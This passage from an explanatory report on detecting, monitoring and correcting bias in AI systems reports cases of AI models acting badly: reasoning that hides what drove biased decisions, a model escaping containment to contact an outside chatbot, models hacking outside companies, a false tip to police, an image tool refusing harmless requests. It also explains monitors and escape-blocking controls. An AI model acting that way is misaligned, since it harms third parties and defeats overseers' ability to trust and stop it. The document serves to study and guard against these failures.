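Name tests only find biases that somebody suspects. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. It then writes two versions of many applications, one with more of a feature and one with less, and the researchers count how often the decision changes. Testing many features produces some false alarms by chance. To limit these, the researchers divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features.

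The search found the known biases and some new ones. For example, two models approved loans 3 to 5 points more often when the application was written in a formal tone. As with cash work in the tax example, a person still has to decide whether tone is a fair reason for the decision.

To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 ways, and they found 34 of them. The search can still miss a real bias if the first model doesn't suggest it. The rewritten applications may also differ in unintended ways. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested features.

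### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer, so reading it can miss bias, even though it seems easier than comparing thousands of applications. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

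Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring. They searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o review it too. Neither check found any mention, even in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's race or sex, and again found no mention of either. One résumé described a military career. When the name on it was "Tamika Williams", the model wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was "Todd Baker", it counted the lack of experience at modern technology companies against him and rejected him. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

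Some models mention possible influences on their decisions more often than others. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But mentioning a feature doesn't prove that it influenced the decision. Grok's responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant to the loan. Training a model to reason at length may not make it disclose more influences. One model trained this way left about as many unmentioned as a related model without that training.

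Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. A long calculation is hard to do without writing down the steps, but a model can easily choose a candidate first and then list strengths and weaknesses. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method is imperfect and may stop working. There are already signs of this in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

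### Can researchers read the bias inside the model?

A model's activations may contain a cause that its words leave out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the translation tool mentioned above, which uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The researchers trained both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which rewards text that captures what the activation contains. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

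The translations can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. They also helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model had wrongly inferred from small clues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The case resembles an unintended bias because the model treated some users differently based on a guess about who they were.

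However, translations sometimes mention details that don't appear in the text the model read, though the general theme is usually right. Even an accurate translation shows only that information is present in the model's activations. A model may represent an applicant's sex just to choose between "he" and "she". To show that the applicant's sex affects the decision, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the decision changes, as Karvonen and Marks did.

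Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that a model that passed the simple test would fail the realistic one. Models with more features related to race or gender seemed to become more biased, but the researchers had tested too few models to be sure.

Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's activations directly. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar move towards practical problems at Google DeepMind. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system to answer questions about another model, including whether that model treats users differently after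 inferring something about their identity. This is still a research plan, so comparing a model's decisions on matched cases remains the stronger test.

### Testing a chain of actions

All the tests above end with a single answer, but companies increasingly use models as agents that carry out a task in many steps. A recruitment agent might search a database, open some profiles, check references, write to candidates and book interviews. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes monitoring such systems through their actions, outputs and other evidence.

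A paired test can work for agents too. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that testers can replace the yes-or-no decision with any measurement that matters for the task. To test the recruitment agent, testers could put the same profile in a simulated database under different names and run the task many times with each name. They would record how often the agent opened the profile, how many references it checked, whether it asked a manager for approval, and how soon it replied. These measurements could show, for example, that one candidate went through three extra checks even though both got interviews.

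Small biases can add up over several steps. Suppose an agent screens candidates in five steps, keeping 90% of one group and 87% of the other at each step. At the end, 59% of the first group and 50% of the second remain. Testing only one step would show a gap of 3 points, but the gap for the whole task is 9.

Agents are also harder to compare than single answers. A different search result at the start can make two runs diverge even if the name had no effect, so testers need to run each version many times and compare averages. They should choose the main measurements in advance, since an agent's log contains hundreds of differences to pick from. The company could make the test more realistic by replaying tasks from its own logs with only the name changed, as long as the replayed agent can't contact real candidates or alter their records.

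## How are harms noticed after release, and can the system be stopped in time?

Tests before release miss some harms, so somebody has to keep measuring a system while it is in use and be able to stop it. The damage from a fault grows with the time people take to notice it and then stop the system, and noticing often takes much longer than stopping.

### Setting up an alarm

To monitor its system, the tax office chooses a measure, such as the share of each group's correct returns that the system flags. It then needs a reference value, which could be the rate from earlier tests or the current rate in another group. It also sets an alarm threshold, the distance from that reference at which somebody has to investigate. The office has to name that person and give them a deadline and the authority to suspend the system. Without a named person, the alarm may go to a shared mailbox that nobody reads.

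A low alert threshold catches small changes but causes more false alarms, and someone who has investigated 20 false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm.

The office can count wrong flags only after inspectors finish their work, but it can see changes in the returns the same day. Banks often measure such drift with the population stability index. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) over all categories, where *e* is a category's share of the training data and *a* is its share of current cases. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is no cause for concern and a total above 0.25 is a major shift.

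Suppose the share of taxpayers who work for cash rises from 25% to 35%. The index is 0.10 × ln(0.35/0.25) − 0.10 × ln(0.65/0.75) = 0.048, which is too low to raise an alarm. But the model in the earlier example flags 48% of people who work for cash and 8% of everyone else, so the share of taxpayers under investigation rises from 18% to 22%. The index can also jump when something the model barely uses changes. It is easy to compute and can give an early hint, but the office still has to count errors.

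### How long does it take to notice a bias?

Suppose a system makes 200 decisions a week in each of two groups, and gets 3% wrong in one group and 2% wrong in the other. Some difference between the groups will appear by chance every week, so the office has to collect enough decisions to tell a real gap from noise. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

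where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups are really equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With rates of 3% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 decisions per group. At 200 a week, that takes 19 weeks.

By then the first group has suffered about 115 wrong decisions, 38 more than it would have at the other group's rate. There is still a one in five chance that the test misses the gap. The size of the gap makes a big difference to the delay:

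| Error rates | Decisions needed per group | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 6 weeks |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 | 19 weeks |
| 2.5% and 2% | 13,800 | 69 weeks |

Detection takes longest for small groups. If the group with the 3% error rate has only 20 decisions a week, detection takes about 115 weeks, even if the other group has 2,000 a week. The office must also add the time it takes to learn whether each decision was right. If an investigation takes 12 weeks, a detection time of 19 weeks becomes 31.

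If an analyst runs the test every week and raises the alarm at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm over 19 weeks is about one in four. The British statistician E. S. Page published a better method for continuous checking in 1954, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, the office keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each error adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.41, and each correct decision subtracts 0.01, but the score never goes below zero. The score keeps falling back when the error rate is 2% and tends to climb when it is 3%.

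If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 4, it takes about seven weeks on average to detect a 3% error rate in a group with 200 decisions a week. A false alarm occurs about once every three years. Most of the time saved comes from treating the normal error rate of 2% as known, instead of estimating it from a second group. The alarm is therefore unreliable if the office measured that rate carelessly before release.

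### Harm that the records hide

These calculations assume that somebody eventually finds out which decisions were wrong, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If an update makes its model too strict with applicants from one district, the few who still get loans will be the safest ones, so their default rate will fall and the lender's monthly report will show an improvement.

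*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a partial solution for cases that are assigned to officials more or less at random. If one official approves 90% of cases and another approves 70%, the lenient official's records show what happened to the kind of people the strict one refused, but not what happened to people whom even the lenient one refused.

The lender could also approve, at random, a few applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it would normally refuse 10,000 people a year, lends to 200 of them and sees 150 repay, it can estimate that 75% of the whole group would have repaid, give or take 6 percentage points. This costs money, but so does turning away good customers. Random approval is harder to justify when a mistake would hurt someone else, as with the release of a violent prisoner.

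A system that directs inspections can create the data that seem to prove it right. Suppose 10% of returns are faulty in each of two districts, but the office has always inspected the first district more, so it has recorded 60 faults there and 40 in the second. The system now divides 100 inspections in the same proportion. Inspectors find six faults in the first district and four in the second, bringing the totals to 66 and 44. The first district still appears to have 50% more faults, however long this continues.

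*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem for police patrols. If one area has even slightly more crime, and the system learns only from crimes that patrols discover, it eventually sends almost every patrol there. Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovery less weight the more likely the patrol was to go to that area. In the tax example, dividing faults by inspections is enough, because six out of 60 and four out of 40 are both 10%. But no calculation helps if a district gets no inspections, so the office should always choose some inspections at random.

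### Who complains, and who doesn't?

The people a system harms may notice a problem long before it shows up in statistics, and their complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. However, most complaints will come from people who know that a decision was wrong, know how to challenge it and expect the challenge to work.

Many people never complain, even when they have a good chance of winning. In 2024, KFF, an American health research organisation, reported on requests for treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older people. Patients and doctors appealed only 9.9% of the refusals in 2022, and 83.2% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 83.2% can't be applied to all refusals, but the lack of an appeal is still poor evidence that a refusal was correct.

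The people who stay silent also differ from those who complain. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, compared complaints to Kansas City's government with independent assessments of its streets. Low-income and minority neighbourhoods reported fewer street problems, despite having greater need. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg) found similar differences in New York and Chicago without using independent inspections. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the tree must exist, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area complain. Both studies concern potholes and trees rather than AI, and complaining about a benefits decision is probably harder than reporting either.

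When groups complain at different rates, complaint counts can misidentify which group is harmed more. If a system makes 200 decisions a week in each of two groups, with error rates of 3% and 2%, then in a year it makes 312 errors in the first group and 208 in the second. If 2% of the people harmed in the first group complain and 10% in the second do, the office handling complaints receives about six from the first group and 21 from the second. Judging by those counts, it would conclude that the second group has the bigger problem.

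The office can correct for this by contacting a random sample of people who did not complain and reviewing their cases. It can also check what share of appeals succeeds in each group, although this is less reliable because the groups may differ in which cases they appeal. Complaints and appeals don't help much with the hiring biases that paired résumés reveal, because a rejected applicant never sees how the same model treated an identical résumé with another name on it.

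Sometimes an outsider notices the harm first. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents began editing a wiki on 24 May 2026. A wiki moderator noticed the edits in June and started deleting them. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site.

One organisation's incident report can also prompt another to search its own records for harms it has missed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. The review found that Anthropic's own models had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year, and nobody had noticed.

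### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Many organisations rely on a person to check each decision before it takes effect. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty system seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the reviewer. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit the evidence to public review.

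Experiments in medicine support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

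*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how systematically biased AI models affect clinicians' diagnoses. The researchers gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems. Without AI help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One leaned towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. When the researchers also showed clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased models, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without help, so the explanations did little to expose the bias.

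Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI critically worked through six cases. Those who received correct advice from a language model scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three of the cases.

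Other studies are more favourable to human reviewers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, which does just as much harm when the advice is wrong.

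Evidence from real work is also encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could check the score against other information about each family, which a reviewer who sees only the score cannot do.

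Human review can also hide a bias from the people who monitor the system. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors in each group, so the error rates in final decisions fall from 3% and 2% to 1.5% and 1%. This is a benefit, but the smaller gap takes 7,700 decisions per group to detect, or 39 weeks instead of 19. The office should therefore measure errors in the system's recommendations before review, as well as in the final decisions. It can also test the reviewers by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

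### Ways to stop a system

Anyone who confirms a fault needs a way to stop the system. The Defense Innovation Board wanted both people and automatic mechanisms to be able to shut down a military system, a principle it called "governable". An automatic stop is fast and works when nobody is available, but false alarms can trigger it, whereas a person can consider the circumstances first.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, along with about ten real ones. If every alarm stopped the agent, the agent would get little done. Companies therefore check alarms in stages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's classifiers pass suspicious activity to an automated investigator,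 which can alert staff. The monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

For a few kinds of action, a false alarm does less harm than a missed detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

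If an update caused the fault, the quickest remedy is often to go back to the earlier version. This works only if the organisation has kept that version and it still runs with the current data and software. It does not help if the earlier version has the same bias, which is likely when the bias comes from training data both versions share.

Many companies limit the damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first. They can spot crashes and obvious errors quickly this way, but not subtle bias. If the new version handles 5% of cases, it makes ten decisions a week for each of the two groups in the earlier example, and detecting the gap between 3% and 2% would take more than seven years.

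Switching to a manual process is safer if enough people still know how to run it. Suppose an agency's system decides 2,000 benefit claims a week and refuses 400 of them, and the remaining staff can judge 400 a week by hand. Shutting the system down would leave 1,600 more people waiting for money every week, which could easily do more harm than the bias. Instead, the agency could let the system keep approving claims and have staff judge the other 400 without seeing its recommendations. Some wrong approvals would get through, but nobody would lose benefits because of the system alone.

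Stopping a system can be dangerous. A self-driving car that switches off in the fast lane endangers its passengers, so its designers have to make sure it can pull over first. A hospital that turns off a biased alarm for deteriorating patients may miss emergencies in every group. Whoever decides whether to stop a faulty system should compare it with whatever would replace it that day, and designers can prepare for this by choosing the replacement before release.

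A system can also pass individual cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. If a wrong decision costs £200 and a manual review costs £20, the system should pass on any case where its chance of being wrong is above 20/200, or 10%. But the model has to estimate this chance itself, and its estimate may be much too low for cases unlike anything in its training data. A separate check can look for such cases by comparing each new case with that data.

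Abstaining may widen a gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that letting models skip uncertain cases improved their average accuracy but helped some groups much less than others. In some tests it lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, because the models were confidently wrong about its members. An organisation that lets a system abstain should therefore compare each group's error rate on the cases the system still decides, and each group's waiting time for manual review.

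### Weeks to notice, minutes to stop

Incidents at two AI companies in 2026 show how much the delay in noticing a harm can differ from the delay in stopping the system. Most involved models that reached real websites during internal tests or research rather than customer use, but the people who ran those websites had no more warning than the public would have.

Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling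 in forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter prevented a wasted investigation but removed the best chance of an early complaint. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

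A faster off switch would have made no difference, because the model had finished before anybody knew. It would also have made little difference in the security failure that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Contractors had gained improper access to some of Anthropic's models, and the way in stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company in April. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors acted deliberately, so this was not an unintended harm, but here too the company found out late.

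OpenAI once detected a problem with a model within minutes but took hours to stop it. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

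In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The system ends a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh at every request.

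If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. This is sensible for research, where an interrupted job wastes time and money, but it would be a bad choice for the hospital alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines such controls with isolated test environments and close monitoring of behaviour.

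| Case | Time to notice | Time to stop after that |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days | Too late to stop |
| Contractors' access to Anthropic's models | Several weeks | 90 minutes |
| OpenAI model's contact with an outside chatbot | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Control Room | Not part of the limit | Up to 35 seconds |

The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to intervene. That decision can come quickly when an agent breaks out of a test environment, because a single forbidden connection shows that something is wrong. Bias is harder to notice because a biased refusal looks like any other, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of them. In the 19-week example, cutting the time to stop from a week to 35 seconds would prevent about two of the first group's 40 extra errors, while halving the time to notice would prevent 19.

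Anthropic built a tool in response to its incidents and tested it on the actions in its report, all of which it blocked. The company also turned off live internet access for every internal evaluation until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

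## Can a bias be removed once it has been found?

Stopping a biased system limits the damage, but most organisations want to use it again, so they have to correct it. Developers can change the outcome the model predicts, the data it learns from, its training objective, its internal representation of each case or the threshold that turns scores into decisions. They can also leave the model alone and change what people do with its output. Each correction works only for some causes of bias.

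### Predicting a different outcome

If a model has learned to predict the wrong thing, its developers can retrain it to predict a more suitable outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the healthcare software that treated cost as a measure of need, using a combination of health and cost instead. The health business editor Michael Walter reports that this cut the bias by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in the labels, so developers did not need a new statistical technique to separate predictions from race.

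A better label can still carry some bias. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, with an average of four chronic conditions per person, but people in the second group see doctors less often and their costs are 25% lower. A model that predicts costs would understate the second group's needs by 25%. If doctors have diagnosed all four conditions in the first group but an average of only 3.6 in the second, a model that predicts diagnoses would still understate the second group's needs by 10%.

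The choice of inputs can also affect which patients a model identifies. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates this for the same kind of care programme. For instance, people who live far from a hospital may have lower costs because they seek less treatment, even if they are just as ill. Adding distance to a model trained on costs could then make it better at predicting cost but worse at identifying need.

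### Why deleting the sensitive attribute usually fails

Removing race or sex from the data doesn't always remove the bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* points out that the healthcare software was biased even though it didn't use race as an input.

In the tax example, cash work alone acted as a proxy for group membership. Several weaker proxies together can have the same effect. Suppose a certain kind of postcode, school and first language are each twice as common in group A as in group B, and unrelated to one another within each group. If the groups are the same size, the odds that someone with all three belongs to A are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, so a model can infer membership with 89% confidence. Deleting the three proxies would remove this information, but also anything useful they reveal about the case.

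Deleting group labels can also make the bias harder to correct, because most of the methods below require developers to know each person's group, at least in the training data.

### Changing what the model learns

Developers can keep all the data but make some records count for more. A common rule gives each record the weight

P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

In the tax example, 200 of 1,000 returns are faulty in the first group and 100 of 1,000 in the second. If faults were unrelated to group, each group would have 150. A faulty return therefore gets a weight of 150/200 = 0.75 in the first group and 150/100 = 1.5 in the second. A correct return gets 850/800 ≈ 1.06 in the first group and 850/900 ≈ 0.94 in the second. In the weighted data, both groups have a 15% fault rate, so group membership no longer helps to predict faults.

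Reweighting training records to even out a difference in recorded rates between groups is sensible if the difference arose because inspectors searched harder in one group. If the difference is real, the model learns a false base rate. Reweighting also can't make up for missing data. Counting 20 self-employed people ten times each gives the model 200 records but still only 20 people to learn from. A welfare model that Amsterdam's city government had reweighted showed a new bias when officials tried it on real applications.

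Another option is to change the goal of training. A learning algorithm normally searches for the model with the fewest errors. A fairness constraint limits the search to models in which, say, the groups' false positive rates differ by at most two percentage points. Developers can also add a penalty for the gap. Suppose one model has a 10% error rate and an 8-point gap, and another has an 11% error rate and a 2-point gap. With a penalty of 0.25 for each point of the gap, their totals are 12 and 11.5, so the algorithm selects the model with the smaller gap. A constraint covers only the measure and groups that developers specify, and the algorithm enforces it only on the training data.

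### Erasing a concept inside the model

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to edit the list of numbers a model uses to represent each case, so that no linear formula can recover a chosen concept, such as gender, from it. A linear formula multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models works on a similar principle.

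Belrose and colleagues proved that linear formulas are useless for predicting gender if and only if men and women have the same average list of numbers. In that case, any linear formula gives both sexes the same average score. Under the usual measures of error, variation around that average cannot improve predictions, so always making the same guess without using the lists works at least as well.

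LEACE rescales the numbers so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated, removes the direction connected with gender, and reverses the rescaling:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the original list, *μ* is the average list, *W* does the rescaling, *P* picks out the direction connected with gender, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE changes the lists less than any other edit of this type that makes the averages equal.

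A non-linear reader may still recover the concept. Suppose one number is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the number identifies every woman. Neural networks can learn operations like this. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every non-linear reader without damaging the lists, unless developers know in detail how the data arose.

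Even a linear classifier can bring some bias back if it is retrained after the bias has been removed. Belrose and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn short biographies into lists of numbers, and trained a linear classifier to guess each person's profession from them. The share of people it classified correctly differed between women and men by 19.8 percentage points, on a type of average across professions. Editing the lists with LEACE cut this gap to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited lists, the gap rose to 15.8 points, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

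Men and women can have the same average overall but different averages within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attribute such as gender is related to the task, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each task category without also destroying the information that linear formulas need for the task.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. If a score gave 10 points for a collapsed lung and none otherwise, X-rays with a tube would average 8.8 points and the rest 1.1. An edit that makes these averages equal has to put X-rays with a tube 7.7 points below others with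 the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then infer from the score whether there is a tube.

After the researchers applied LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They proposed a variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. It recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE, but a reader can still guess from the diagnosis whether there is a tube. The study is about privacy, but this conflict is closely related to the conflict between fairness measures, which no correction method can avoid.

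### Separate thresholds

An organisation that can't retrain a model, perhaps because it bought the model from a supplier, can set a different threshold for each group. If the tax office investigates people in the first group who score above 0.5 and people in the second who score above 0.4, it can bring the groups' false positive rates closer together. But it would then investigate someone who scores 0.45 only if they were in the second group. The office could instead investigate a random share of the flagged people in one group, though two people with identical records may then get different decisions. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the moral implications of both methods. Both also require the office to know each person's group when it decides, and the law may forbid using that information.

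A correction that works at one threshold can fail at another. Suppose 10% of one group score 0.9 and another 10% score 0.6, while in a second group 2% score 0.9 and 18% score 0.6. Everyone else scores below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 selects 20% of each group. If a budget cut forces the organisation to raise the threshold to 0.7, the new threshold selects 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, applied several common bias-reduction methods to census data and found that the gap in selection rates between groups varied widely with the threshold.

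### Equality by making people worse off

If screening software detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another, its developers could equalise the rates by lowering the first to 80%. Doctors would then miss ten more of every 100 cancers in the first group, and nobody in the second group would benefit. In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued that fairness methods often do this, which they called levelling down. The separate thresholds that Tomar tested are an example of levelling down.

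Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell proposed setting a minimum for every group instead. If the minimum detection rate were 85%, the developers would have to improve results for the second group and would have no reason to worsen them for the first. Improving a group's results isn't always feasible. Goethals and colleagues point out that raising a group's detection rate to match another's may mean flagging everyone in it, and that raising its precision enough may be impossible.

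Goethals and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original criticism, argue that some levelling is unavoidable when places are limited. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups with 100 sick patients each, and gives 60 to the first group and 40 to the second. The second group can get more only if the first gets fewer. Moving appointments to the worse-off group helps it until the two groups are equal, so doing the most for the worst-off group leads to equality. The clinic would be levelling down if it left appointments empty to make the groups equal.

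Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, think that people can reasonably disagree about whether a gap between groups is unjust. They see group fairness as a question of who bears the mistakes that every real system makes. If a system must detect at least 80% of cancers in each group, one that detects 81% in one group and 99% in another passes. Some people would accept this because both groups get adequate care, while others would consider the gap itself a sign of injustice.

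For cancer screening, the case against levelling down is very strong, because the extra missed cancers help nobody. That doesn't make the 18-point gap acceptable. Developers could keep the better group's results and treat the gap as a reason to collect more data on the group with worse results. Jobs and clinic places are limited, so one person can gain only if another loses, and a minimum alone can't settle how to share them.

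### Changing what happens after a flag

Changing the consequences of a decision is sometimes easier than changing the model. Suppose the tax office replaces its 12-week investigations with a request by letter for one document, which takes a week to resolve. The average delay for people with correct returns falls from 1.8 weeks to about one day in the first group, and from 0.8 weeks to half a day in the second. The two groups are still flagged at the same unequal rates, but the flags do much less harm.

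This approach leaves the bias in the model, so the gap in false positive rates will matter again if another department later uses the same flags to decide whom to prosecute. A second review by a person has the problems described earlier, since reviewers often accept wrong recommendations.

An organisation can also add places and direct them to the disadvantaged group. Goethals and colleagues note that this is often politically easier than taking places from people who already have them.

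### Do corrections last?

A correction can stop working when the population changes. Suppose the tax office drops a random half of the first group's flags, which cuts that group's flag rate from 24% to 12%, the same as the second group's. If the share of cash workers in the second group then rises from 10% to 30%, its flag rate rises to 20%. The first group's rate is still 12%, so the correction now disadvantages the second group.

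LEACE's guarantee also applies only to the data developers used to fit the edit. He and colleagues explain that some difference between the groups' averages usually remains in new data. Halving that difference takes about four times as many cases.

Groups that nobody measured get little protection. Developers need to know people's gender to fit an edit that removes information about gender, so they can't do the same for religion if they have no data on it. Correcting one gap may also widen another, as Tomar's audit showed.

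Developers should keep the test that revealed the bias and repeat it whenever they retrain the model, change the decision threshold or start using the system for new people. They also need tests for groups that the correction did not target.

### When a correction goes too far

In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after launching the feature. Google explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Its users are all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity.

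But the tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to show white people. Google had not meant the model to refuse to show any group. Raghavan wrote that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

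The original concern was reasonable, but the correction was also applied to cases that did not need it. To catch this, testers need some requests where the output should change, such as "a football player" for an image generator, and others where it should stay the same, such as "a German soldier in 1943". Google said it would test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

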